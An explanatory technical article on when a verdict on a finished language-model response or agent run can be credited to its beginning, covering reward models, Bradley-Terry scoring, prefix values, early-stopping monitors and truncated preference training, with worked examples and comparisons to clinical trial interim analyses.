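# When a Judgment of a Finished Response Can Be Credited to Its Beginning

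## Whole-response labels and the uses made of them part-way

A whole-response label is a verdict on a language model's finished work. For example, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question, or software tests run against code that an AI agent has submitted. Developers collect many of these verdicts to train and evaluate models. Many methods also apply a verdict to a part of the work that nobody judged separately, such as the first half of an answer or the first twenty steps of an agent's run. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean for that part, and it can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

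### How models write and agents act

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Earlier tokens don't change, so a model that has written a falsehood can only correct it later in the response. Because sampling is usually random, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

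An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as running a command or looking up a customer's order. The environment returns an observation, and the model reads it before choosing the next action. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, write a complete run as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T),$$

where $x$ is the instruction, the $a$'s are actions and the $o$'s are observations. To each run they attach a single outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such runs often take anywhere from 10 to more than 100 turns and fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bit of judgment covers a great deal of text.

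A *trajectory* is either the tokens of a response or an agent's actions together with the observations that follow them. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to some point. The *continuation policy* is the model, with its sampling settings, that will finish the trajectory from there. How the trajectory ends depends on this policy as well as on the prefix. The same half-written proof may have a good chance of being completed correctly if a strong model finishes it, and almost none if a weak one does.

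### Verdicts on finished work

A *preference label* records which of two complete responses to the same prompt was better. Because it only compares them, both may be excellent or both poor. An *outcome label* records whether one complete trajectory succeeded or failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, an agent's patch succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before.

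An agent's outcome is a fact about the world rather than about the text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Code can check that easily, but people or other language models have to grade work that has no such test. Any of these graders can be wrong, even about a finished run. Anthropic reports that on one flight-booking task its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

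An *inherited label* is a label that someone gives to a complete trajectory and then applies to its prefix. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the first ten numbers of the Fibonacci sequence, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The first six numbers are correct, but the seventh should be 8, so the response is wrong. If the first six numbers inherit the label of the whole response, they count as a failure, even though they also begin the correct answer, from which they would inherit a success.

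### Reward models

Training a language model on human judgments takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model to imitate the judges. This *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. The standard recipe comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Suppose each response $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Now write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

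$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \text{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2).$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reward of 2 does not show that a response is good.

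Training adjusts the model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, that is 0.31 if the judge preferred the first response and 1.31 if the judge preferred the second. In the usual design, the score comes from the model's internal state at the last token of the response. The penalty therefore applies to that final score and doesn't directly constrain the score the model would output if someone stopped it halfway through the response.

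*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines an *outcome reward model* as one that evaluates the whole response and a *process reward model* as one that evaluates each reasoning step separately. A process reward model for mathematics might mark each line of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome reward model would estimate only whether the final answer is right, so it would give full marks to a solution that reached the right number through two errors that cancelled out.

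Researchers do not always follow these definitions. Lambert notes that they have used "outcome reward model" in several ways, and in the version he treats as canonical, the model makes a prediction at every token. Its training data copy the final label, 1 or 0, onto each token of the response, which is a direct form of label inheritance. Process reward models can depend on label inheritance too. Human annotators can check solutions line by line, but this is slow and expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that derive their step-level labels from the correctness of the final answer. Readers can therefore tell from a model's name what it scores, but not who, if anyone, judged the steps.

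### Where final verdicts reach unfinished work

**Scoring partial text.** Some methods steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it. At each position, they take the most likely next tokens and score the text so far with a reward model. They add a multiple of that score to each token's log-probability and choose the next token from the totals, so they need a score for unfinished text. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes applying a Bradley-Terry model trained on complete responses directly to partial ones when a task has no clear steps, as in general question answering. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) train the reward model on partial texts instead. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same point and assume that the beginning of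 the winner beats the beginning of the loser. They state this assumption explicitly and make it because most preference datasets contain no comparisons of partial text, and people would find such comparisons hard to make.

**Cutting preference data short.** Developers can also train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trim the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keep the original label. In their example, a request to explain how solar panels work, the preferred answer begins by saying that PV cells absorb sunlight during the day, and the rejected one says that they discharge mystical energy from moonbeams. Both answers start with "PV cells", so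 no label could separate them after two words, but a few more words show why one was preferred. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut more, keeping between a quarter and half of each response, on the hypothesis that whatever makes one response better tends to show early.

**Halting runs.** A failing agent can use many tokens before it fails, so stopping it early can save some of them. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small monitor on prefixes of coding runs, each paired with its run's final label and some measures of progress. The monitor then stops new runs that it predicts will fail. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens, depending on the model behind the agent. A monitor's *false alarm rate*, here about 5%, is the share of would-be successes that it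 halts or flags as failures. Its *power* is the share of failing runs that it catches before they end.

"Recall" means different things in different papers. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of failures caught. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose monitor reads the agent model's internal activations, uses it for the share of successful runs that the monitor does not stop, so a 90% recall target there permits a 10% false alarm rate. *BAGEN* (2026), which studies whether agents can foresee running out of budget, uses plainer terms for the two mistakes. A *false abort* stops a run that would have succeeded, and a *false continue* lets a run go on that will fail. Reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Among the models in that study, GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens on failed runs, 64%, but also had the highest rate of false aborts, 6.6%.

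**Training agents on unfinished runs.** In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the behavior in the better attempts more likely. Running every attempt to its end can take most of the computation. Gill and colleagues stop an attempt once a predictor's confidence in the outcome is high enough, and they use the predicted outcome as the reward. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, this cut the computation for training by up to 47.3%, with a success rate close to that of ordinary training. This extends whole-response labels further than the other uses do, because a predictor trained on finished runs judges a run that never finishes, and the agent learns from that judgment as if it were a real outcome. Other designs use a prediction only to decide when to stop. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning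 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called ESPO, which stops an attempt when a score computed during sampling crosses a threshold derived from an estimate of the eventual reward. ESPO then counts every stopped attempt as a failure, whatever the estimate was, and places the penalty at the stopping point.

### Early verdicts in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have dealt with early verdicts for decades. An *interim analysis* is a planned check of a trial's data before the trial ends, at which the organizers may stop because the treatment already appears to work (stopping for efficacy) or because the trial looks very unlikely to show that it does (stopping for futility). Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials with interim analyses*, work through a hypothetical trial that would end after 385 events, such as deaths or relapses. Its interim analyses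 come after 129 and 257 events, when the *information fraction*, the share of the planned information collected so far, is one third and two thirds. At the first, the committee is to recommend stopping for futility if patients on the new treatment are faring no better than the others. If the treatment really cuts the rate of events by a quarter, the trial would detect the benefit 80% of the time without the futility rules and 78% of the time with them, because a useful treatment sometimes starts poorly and the trial stops. A useless treatment can also have a lucky start, leading the organizers to declare success too soon. The design limits the chance of that to 2.5% over the whole trial, which requires stricter thresholds than a single test at the end would need.

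### Three claims about an inherited label

Someone who applies the verdict on a finished response to a prefix of it may be claiming any of three things. The Fibonacci answer shows how they differ. Suppose a model has written "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" and from there completes the list correctly in nine attempts out of ten.

*The label is right for this prefix.* This claim is false for the tenth attempt, where the model writes six good numbers and then 10 instead of 8. The answer fails, so the six good numbers are labeled as failing too. Someone has to examine the prefix itself to discover this, because the verdict on the whole answer doesn't show where the mistake is.

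*Such labels are right on average.* Over many attempts, nine in ten copies of the prefix are labeled successes and one in ten a failure, and the average, 0.9, is the chance that this model succeeds from there. The occasional failure label does not harm a learner that sees enough of the others. But the average depends on both the prefix and the continuation policy (it is the *value* of the prefix under that policy), and a weaker model finishing the same six numbers might succeed only half the time. Nikulkov likewise cautions that scores of this kind capture the expected result after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

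*Decisions based on the labels have bounded error.* The claim is that a rule, such as "halt the run when the predicted chance of success drops below 20%", will stop no more than a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded. Accurate averages do not guarantee this, because a monitor that checks after every number has ten chances to raise a false alarm. Good labels are not required either. A developer can hold even a poor monitor to a 5% false alarm rate by setting its threshold on finished runs that resemble the new ones, but the monitor will then miss most of the failures.

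## What an inherited label tells a learner about a prefix

Training that compares only complete responses leaves the scores of their beginnings open. Rashid and colleagues prove this in the first theorem of their paper: a reward model can fit every preference between complete responses and still give a prefix any score at all. To see why, write the score of a response with $n$ tokens as a sum of contributions, one per token:

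$$r(y_1 \ldots y_n) = c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n.$$

Training constrains only the total score. The score of a prefix is a partial sum, such as $c_1 + c_2$, which training doesn't determine because many different sets of contributions add up to the same total. For example, the last contribution could equal the whole score and all the others could be zero. Such a model ranks complete responses correctly but gives every unfinished one a score of zero, so anyone using it to steer a language model would get no guidance until the final token.

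The theorem shows only that meaningless prefix scores are possible. The same paper gives some evidence that real reward models produce them, from a small experiment with 40 pairs of summaries. The researchers cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then picked the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, no better than guessing. With about ten pairs at each length, these figures are rough.

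### What training on inherited labels recovers

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on prefixes that inherit the label, and their Lemma 2 describes the result. If the data are unlimited and the reward model is flexible enough, then for any prefixes $a$ and $b$ of responses to the same prompt,

$$\text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)) = P(\text{the response beginning with } a \text{ beats the one beginning with } b).$$

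The scores are no longer arbitrary, because they predict which of the two complete responses won, given only how each began. The prediction is still about the complete responses, since nobody compared the beginnings $a$ and $b$ directly.

The lemma covers prefixes of different lengths, but the training compares only prefixes of equal length. Adding 5 to the score of every ten-token prefix would change none of those comparisons, so the scores of a ten-token prefix and a twenty-token prefix can't be meaningfully compared. This is harmless when the scores only help to choose the next token, because all the candidates are the same length, but it would mislead someone who tracked the score as a response grew.

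The phrase "flexible enough" also needs qualifying. A reward model gives each prefix one number, and differences between these numbers cannot reproduce every possible set of win rates. If $a$ usually beats $b$, $b$ usually beats $c$, and $c$ usually beats $a$, no scores will fit, however large the model. The lemma is therefore exact only when the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Theorem 3 in the same paper is about the text that such scores produce. In the usual theory of training on human feedback, the ideal trained model gives each complete response a probability proportional to

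$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. One can write the same formula for prefixes of any fixed length, and each length then has its own ideal policy. Rashid and colleagues show that their token-by-token method samples from a ratio: the policy for prefixes of length $i$ divided by the policy for length $i-1$. These are different policies, so no single trained model would write text in this way. Sampling exactly from the policy for complete responses would require a sum over every possible ending of every candidate token, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length. They accept the ratio as the price of a method that can run at all.

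### A worked example

Suppose that responses beginning with prefix A succeed 70% of the time and responses beginning with prefix B succeed 40% of the time. Draw one response of each kind, independently. There are four possible results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 28% | 42% |
| **A fails** | 12% | 18% |

When both succeed or both fail, the pair produces no label. That leaves the 42% of cases in which A wins and the 12% in which B wins. A therefore wins 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%, of labeled pairs. The other 22% of labels wrongly rank B's prefix above A's, even though A has the better chance of success.

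A learner can still recover the right relationship from these labels. The odds in favor of A are 0.42/0.12 = 3.5. Writing $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ for the two success rates, the same odds are

$$\frac{V(A)\,(1-V(B))}{V(B)\,(1-V(A))} = \frac{V(A)/(1-V(A))}{V(B)/(1-V(B))}.$$

The right-hand side divides A's own odds of success by B's. The logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is called the *logit* of $p$, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

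$$\log 3.5 = \text{logit}(0.7) - \text{logit}(0.4) = 0.85 - (-0.41) = 1.25.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores. So if every prefix has the score $r = \text{logit}(V)$, plus a constant shared by all prefixes, the model predicts the win rate of every pair exactly. When outcomes are success or failure and draws are independent, Bradley-Terry training on inherited labels therefore recovers the logit of each prefix's success rate, up to that constant.

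Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general condition behind this result. The Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly if, for each prompt, the process that produces the data draws the winner from one distribution, $p_+$, and the loser independently from another, $p_-$. The score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. In the example, $p_+$ describes how successful responses begin and $p_-$ how failed ones do. If a prefix has overall frequency $f$ and success rate $V$, and the prompt's overall success rate is $s$, then $p_+ = fV/s$ and $p_- = f(1-V)/(1-s)$. The frequency cancels in the ratio, which leaves

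$$\log\frac{p_+}{p_-} = \text{logit}(V) - \text{logit}(s).$$

The last term is the same for all prefixes of responses to one prompt, so it cancels in every comparison between them. Preference labels therefore show how prefixes differ but not how good any of them is. Two prefixes that succeed about 13% and 4% of the time would also produce a 78% win rate. A developer who wants to halt responses with less than a 20% chance of success would want to keep A and B and halt these two, but could not tell the two cases apart from the comparisons alone.

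If only the order of the prefixes matters, the exact formula is unnecessary. A proof in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) weights each ordered pair by the chance that its first member succeeds and its second fails, as in the 42% and 12% above. When two items have different success rates, the order that puts the higher rate first has the larger weight. A scorer that ranks random successes above random failures as often as possible must therefore rank items by success rate.

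The example also shows the size of the mismatch in Theorem 3. Suppose A and B are equally likely next steps, and the goal is to write only the responses that would have succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the model should choose A over B in the ratio 0.7 to 0.4, or 1.75 to 1. Decoding with the learned scores and $\beta = 1$ instead multiplies each step's probability by its odds of success, which favors A by 3.5 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ could correct the ratio for this pair but would be wrong for others.

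### The value of a prefix as a forecast

The success rates in the example are prefix values. For any final reward $R$ and continuation policy $\pi$, the value of a prefix is the conditional expectation

$$V^\pi(\text{prefix}) = E_\pi[R \mid \text{prefix}],$$

which means the average reward over all the endings that $\pi$ might write, weighted by their probabilities. When $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this average is the probability of success.

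The value of a prefix, its chance of success, can change sharply within one response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to reason, estimates values by sampling many endings from different points in a response. In one response, the model correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 between those two points. In another, a correct counting step raised the estimate by 0.430. Inherited labels do not reflect these changes because every prefix of a response gets the same label, 0 or 1.

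A learner can nevertheless discover them, because the same or similar prefixes occur in other responses that end differently. Suppose it must choose a prediction $f$ for a prefix and pays a penalty of $(R-f)^2$ each time. Averaged over endings, the penalty is

$$E[(R-f)^2] = \text{Var}(R) + (V-f)^2.$$

The learner cannot change the variance, so the best choice is $f = V$. Nikulkov proves a more general version for responses of varying length and uses it to train a reward model whose score at each token predicts its final score.

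A more direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to finish the prefix many times. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the usual procedure for process reward models, which is to sample $N$ endings from a stated policy, count the $K$ that succeed, and use $K/N$ as the target. An inherited outcome label is the same estimate with $N = 1$. If the true value is 0.7, the standard error is 0.11 with 16 endings and 0.46 with one. The single label is correct on average, but a learner has to rely on other responses for almost all of the precision in its estimate.

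As a response grows, its values form a *Doob martingale*, a sequence of forecasts of one final quantity in which each forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts. For example, suppose a prefix has value 0.7. Three-quarters of the time the model takes a good next step, which raises the value to 0.8, and otherwise it takes a bad one, which lowers it to 0.4. The average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, the value before the step. If the average were 0.75, 75% of responses with this prefix would succeed, and 0.7 would have been the wrong forecast.

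This property requires a fixed continuation policy and forecasts that use everything in the prefix. The value of an individual response can still change sharply, as the drop of 0.992 shows, but changes in value can't follow a predictable trend. If a monitor's predictions for unfinished runs tend to rise from one step to the next, they are not the true values for the policy finishing those runs.

Bradley-Terry scores are logits, so they don't have this property even when training recovers them perfectly. Suppose a value of 0.7 becomes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time. The average value stays at 0.7, but the average logit rises from 0.85 to 1.10. So a score on the logit scale can drift upward without any improvement. Wang and colleagues' method uses a different advantage of the logit scale. Each new token adds a fixed amount to the logit of the value, the logarithm of how much more likely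 the token is in responses that go on to succeed than in those that go on to fail.

The martingale property also makes early prefixes hard to learn about. The spread of values across responses to a prompt never shrinks as tokens are added. All the responses have the same value before the first token, and each has a value of 0 or 1 at the end. Early prefixes therefore tend to have similar values, and small differences take a lot of data to detect. In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, spacing the true scores more evenly, without changing their order, made the learned ranking more accurate, especially when there were few comparisons.

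In practice, this can cause a learner to fail even when its targets are right on average. Wang and colleagues tested how well a standard value model predicted whether the value would rise or fall between two points in a response. It was right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end.

### When outcomes have grades

The exact result above fails for most human preferences, because they concern quality, which comes in degrees. Suppose a judge always prefers the response with the higher grade. Responses that begin with prefix C always get a 5. Those that begin with D get a 6 60% of the time and a 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.6. D wins 60% of its comparisons with C, so Bradley-Terry training gives D the higher score, although C has the higher expected reward.

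If we add prefix E, whose responses always earn a 4, C beats E every time, so C should score far above E. But D beats each of them 60% of the time, which would require C and E to have equal scores. No set of scores satisfies both requirements, so training can only produce a compromise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain what the compromise is. They study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. Their main examples are the judge's identity and instructions, but the unseen endings of two prefixes also fit the definition. They prove that when all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks alternatives by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the others. In the example with three prefixes, C beats D 40% of the time and E always,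 for an average of 70%. D averages 60%, so C ranks above D, although D ranked higher when the data contained only those two. The order of two prefixes can therefore depend on what else the dataset contains.

They also show that this problem disappears if the endings of every prefix vary around their average in the same way, independently and without unusual gaps in the distribution. Borda count and expected reward then produce the same order. Prefixes that commit to a risky plan break this condition, because their endings vary more than those of a cautious plan. In general, no method can recover the order of expected rewards from comparisons alone, however many there are.

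Two grades are also a special case in other work on ranking. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that with two outcomes, any increasing function of the success probability is a best scoring rule, while with more grades a single best rule may not exist. When the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest fit over the pairs compared in the data. More data don't remove the remaining error. In their synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula could fit and 6.6 when it could not.

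The logit result is therefore exact for labels such as "the tests passed", and only an approximation for preferences between chat responses.

### When every single label is right

An inherited label is right in every case only if no ending the policy might write can reverse the verdict. With success-or-failure outcomes, a label is wrong only when the better prefix leads to failure and the worse one to success. Every label is therefore right if the better prefix always leads to success or the worse one always leads to failure. Some prefixes do determine the outcome. For example, a response that has already used 150 words cannot meet a 100-word limit, whatever its ending. By contrast, an answer that starts by saying solar panels run on moonbeams can still be correct if it goes on to call this a common myth.

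*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods that search among partial solutions, applies the same standard to discarding them. Discarding a prefix is safe only if the test used is sound, meaning that it never rejects a prefix that could still lead to a correct answer. Learned value models are generally not guaranteed to be sound. For example, even if a value of 0.02 is accurate, one in fifty responses with that prefix would succeed.

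### Whose endings the labels describe

Labels are right on average only if the endings in the data come from the policy that will finish the new prefixes, or from one that matches its success rate from each prefix. Nikulkov points out that a reward model trained on stored responses predicts endings like those in its training data. If the language model changes during reinforcement learning, its endings change too, and the predictions may no longer apply.

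This creates a tradeoff for anyone who wants to steer several models with one scorer. Controlled decoding trains a prefix scorer on endings sampled from the model it will guide, so each new model needs a new scorer. Rashid and colleagues instead train a scorer on an existing preference dataset and use it with any model, which they count as an advantage over controlled decoding. But its scores reflect how the responses in that dataset ended, and a different model may do better or worse from the same point. Guidance creates a mismatch even in controlled decoding, because the guided model no longer writes the endings that the unguided model would have written.

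Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of process reward models with the share of sampled endings that were correct. The reward models often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which language model finishes the response and how it samples, and the reward model receives neither as input.

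Such errors can lead a developer to plan too few attempts. Suppose a developer wants a 99% chance that at least one of several attempts to finish a prefix is correct. With an estimated success rate of 0.7 per attempt, four attempts are enough. If the true rate for the model in use is 0.4, four attempts give only an 87% chance, and the developer needs ten.

Park and colleagues note that a scorer can overestimate and still rank prefixes correctly, as long as it preserves their order. But a change of policy can reverse that order. For example, a strong model might finish a short proof with a difficult last step 90% of the time and a long, routine proof 70% of the time, while a weak model finishes them 20% and 50% of the time. A scorer trained on the strong model's endings would steer the weak model toward the short proof, which it is less likely to finish, and no adjustment that kept the scores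 in the same order could fix this.

Grading errors matter less if they are unrelated to the prefix. If a grader reverses 10% of all verdicts at random, A's apparent success rate falls from 70% to 66% and B's rises from 40% to 42%. The difference shrinks, but A still ranks higher. A grader that favors responses with confident openings would do more harm, because those openings would appear to lead to success more often than they do.

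### How the choice of pairs distorts the odds

The example with A and B also assumed that each winner was a random success and each loser a random failure. Drawing more responses doesn't break this assumption by itself. A developer could sample eight, pick one success and one failure at random, and still recover the logit of each prefix's value, because the choice depends only on the outcomes.

Many developers choose by finer grades instead. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study the common practice of sampling $N$ responses to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or another chosen at random. Both responses come from the same batch, and the winner always has the higher grade, so they are not independent draws. As a result, a Bradley-Terry model generally cannot fit the pairs exactly.

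Pukdee and colleagues prove that when each training pair consists of the best and worst of $N$ complete responses, the differences between learned scores approach the differences between target scores as $N$ grows, provided the scores are bounded and no two responses tie. A response's target score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it would be the best of $N$ to how often it would be the worst. The target scores change with $N$, but they always rank complete responses in order of quality.

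Prefixes don't have the same protection, because each one has many endings and only the most extreme of them enter the data. Suppose that responses beginning with F score 7 in 80% of cases and 2 in the rest, while those beginning with G score 4 in 80% of cases and 9 in the rest. F averages 6 and G averages 5. If 5 is a passing grade, F passes 80% of the time and G 20%. If we compare one random response of each kind, the F response scores higher 64% of the time.

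Suppose we sample eight responses, each equally likely to begin with F or G, and keep only the best and the worst. In 57% of batches, at least one response scores a 9, and the best response then begins with G. At least one response scores a 2 in 57% of batches as well, and the worst then begins with F. The pairs therefore overrepresent G's rare excellent endings and F's rare terrible ones. Among pairs that contain both prefixes, the F response is the better one in only 35%. A reward model trained on these pairs would favor G, and more data would only reinforce that preference.

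Other ways of making pairs cause different distortions. Pukdee and colleagues warn that if someone creates the winner by editing the loser, the two responses are so closely related that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data. Drawing winners from a strong model and losers independently from a weak one restores the exact fit, but the scores then measure how much more often the strong model writes a given prefix, rather than the prefix's value. If the strong model opens 30% of its answers with "Certainly" and the weak model only 10%, the word gets a score of $\log 3$, even if it has no effect on how the answer turns out.

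## How often final labels agree with the quality of beginnings

To check whether the label a beginning inherits from the finished response is right, researchers need a second verdict on that beginning. They can judge a model's new completion of the text, or have a judge read the fragment as it stands. Published rates of agreement range from below 45% to 98.9%, mostly because studies differ in how much text they removed and who judged what remained.

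### Clips from ranked demonstrations

Inherited labels were used before chat models existed. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Its method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each moment so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. Twelve demonstrations of a game yield only 66 pairs, so T-REX compared thousands of short clips, each of which inherited the rank of its demonstration. For the robots, a clip covered 50 steps of a 1,000-step run.

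The researchers accepted that labeling clips by the ranking of the games they came from gives "noisy preference labels", since a clip from a good game may show a bad moment. For most of the Atari games, they added a rule that the clip from the better demonstration could not start earlier than the clip from the worse one. Without this rule, a clip from late in a poor game could be ranked below the opening of a good one, even though the player had got further. In the racing game Enduro, the program learned too little from short clips to score any points, so the researchers went back to whole demonstrations, using fewer frames from each.

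T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. Brown and colleagues did not count how many clips had the wrong label, but they tested the effect of ranking errors by swapping neighboring demonstrations. For a simulated hopping robot, the method performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. So a learner can succeed with many wrong labels, and good training results are only weak evidence that the labels are right.

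### Finishing a shortened response again

Xiao and colleagues report the highest rates of agreement for text. Their method, POET, trims the longer response in each preference pair to the length of the shorter one. They define the quality of a prefix as its value. To test whether the original ranking still holds after trimming, they had a model write a new ending for the trimmed response, then used a reward model called ArmoRM to compare the result with the unchanged shorter response.

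They did this in three settings:

- The ranking held in 91.4% of cases when the model Zephyr finished responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs.
- It held in 93.8% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written the responses and a weaker reward model had labeled them.
- It held in 98.5% when the same Llama model had written the responses and ArmoRM had labeled them.

This is a mild test, because the cut shortens only the longer response. If the two responses have 200 and 220 tokens, it removes the last 9% of the longer one. If they have 50 and 400, it removes the last 87.5%. The averages mix both kinds of pair, so a developer can't use them to determine how reliable a label is after the first tenth of a response.

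The choice of judge also affects the agreement rate. In the 98.5% setting, ArmoRM supplied both the original labels and the check, so the figure measures ArmoRM's consistency with itself. In the 93.8% setting, the two reward models may have ranked some of the complete responses differently, which would lower agreement even if no response had been cut short. People did not judge the new endings in any of the three settings.

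### A plateau in the average gap

Xiao and colleagues also offer a more general argument for reusing final labels. They took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut both responses at various points, and had Zephyr and a Llama model finish each prefix several times. At each cutting point, they measured how much better the preferred response's prefix was than the rejected one's, averaged over all pairs. This gap appeared early, grew more and more slowly, and leveled off. They conclude that the original ranking still holds for the prefixes if the cut comes late enough.

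The average gap can level off even when many individual labels are wrong about the beginnings. Suppose the gap at the cut is +3 in 60% of pairs and −2 in the other 40%, and by the end it is +1 in every pair. The average is 1 at both points, so the curve is flat, but the final label is wrong about the beginning in 40% of pairs.

The inference would be much stronger if the model finishing the prefixes had also written the original responses, and the judge scoring them had also picked the winners. A prefix's value equals the average result of its endings, so a response that trails by 2 at the cut must, on average, still trail by 2 at the end. It could not always win by 1. Write $D_k$ for the first response's lead over the second at the cut and $D_T$ for its final lead. Measured from the eventual winner's side, the average gap at the cut is the left-hand term in

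$$E[\text{sign}(D_T)\, D_k] \;\le\; E|D_k| \;\le\; E|D_T|.$$

The first inequality holds because changing the sign of a number can't make it larger than its absolute value. The second holds because $D_k$ is an average of possible values of $D_T$, and positive and negative values can cancel. The right-hand term is the average gap between the finished responses. If the curve has already reached that value at the cut, all three terms are equal, and any response that leads at the cut must win.

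UltraFeedback doesn't meet these conditions, since other models wrote its responses and the labels are not ArmoRM's. Even when the conditions hold, labels can be wrong for pairs with close scores if the curve is only nearly flat. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs the responses differ by 10 points, and the full difference is already present at the cut. In the other 20, the final scores differ by 0.1 points, and the eventual winner is as likely to be behind as ahead at the cut. The average gap rises only from 8.00 to 8.02 after the cut, but about ten of the labels are wrong. The consistency rates are therefore better evidence than the plateau, because they count each pair separately.

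### Results of training on the shortened pairs

The table shows the results of Xiao and colleagues training four models with DPO, first on complete pairs and then on trimmed ones. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of user requests. Another language model compares the trained model's answers to these requests with a baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for these judges' tendency to favor long answers.

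| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The length-controlled rate rose for all four, but two raw rates fell. Llama-3-Instruct also lost 7.2 points on Arena-Hard, which consists of technical questions. The researchers attribute the lower raw rates to shorter answers. Llama-3-Instruct's answers were about a fifth shorter.

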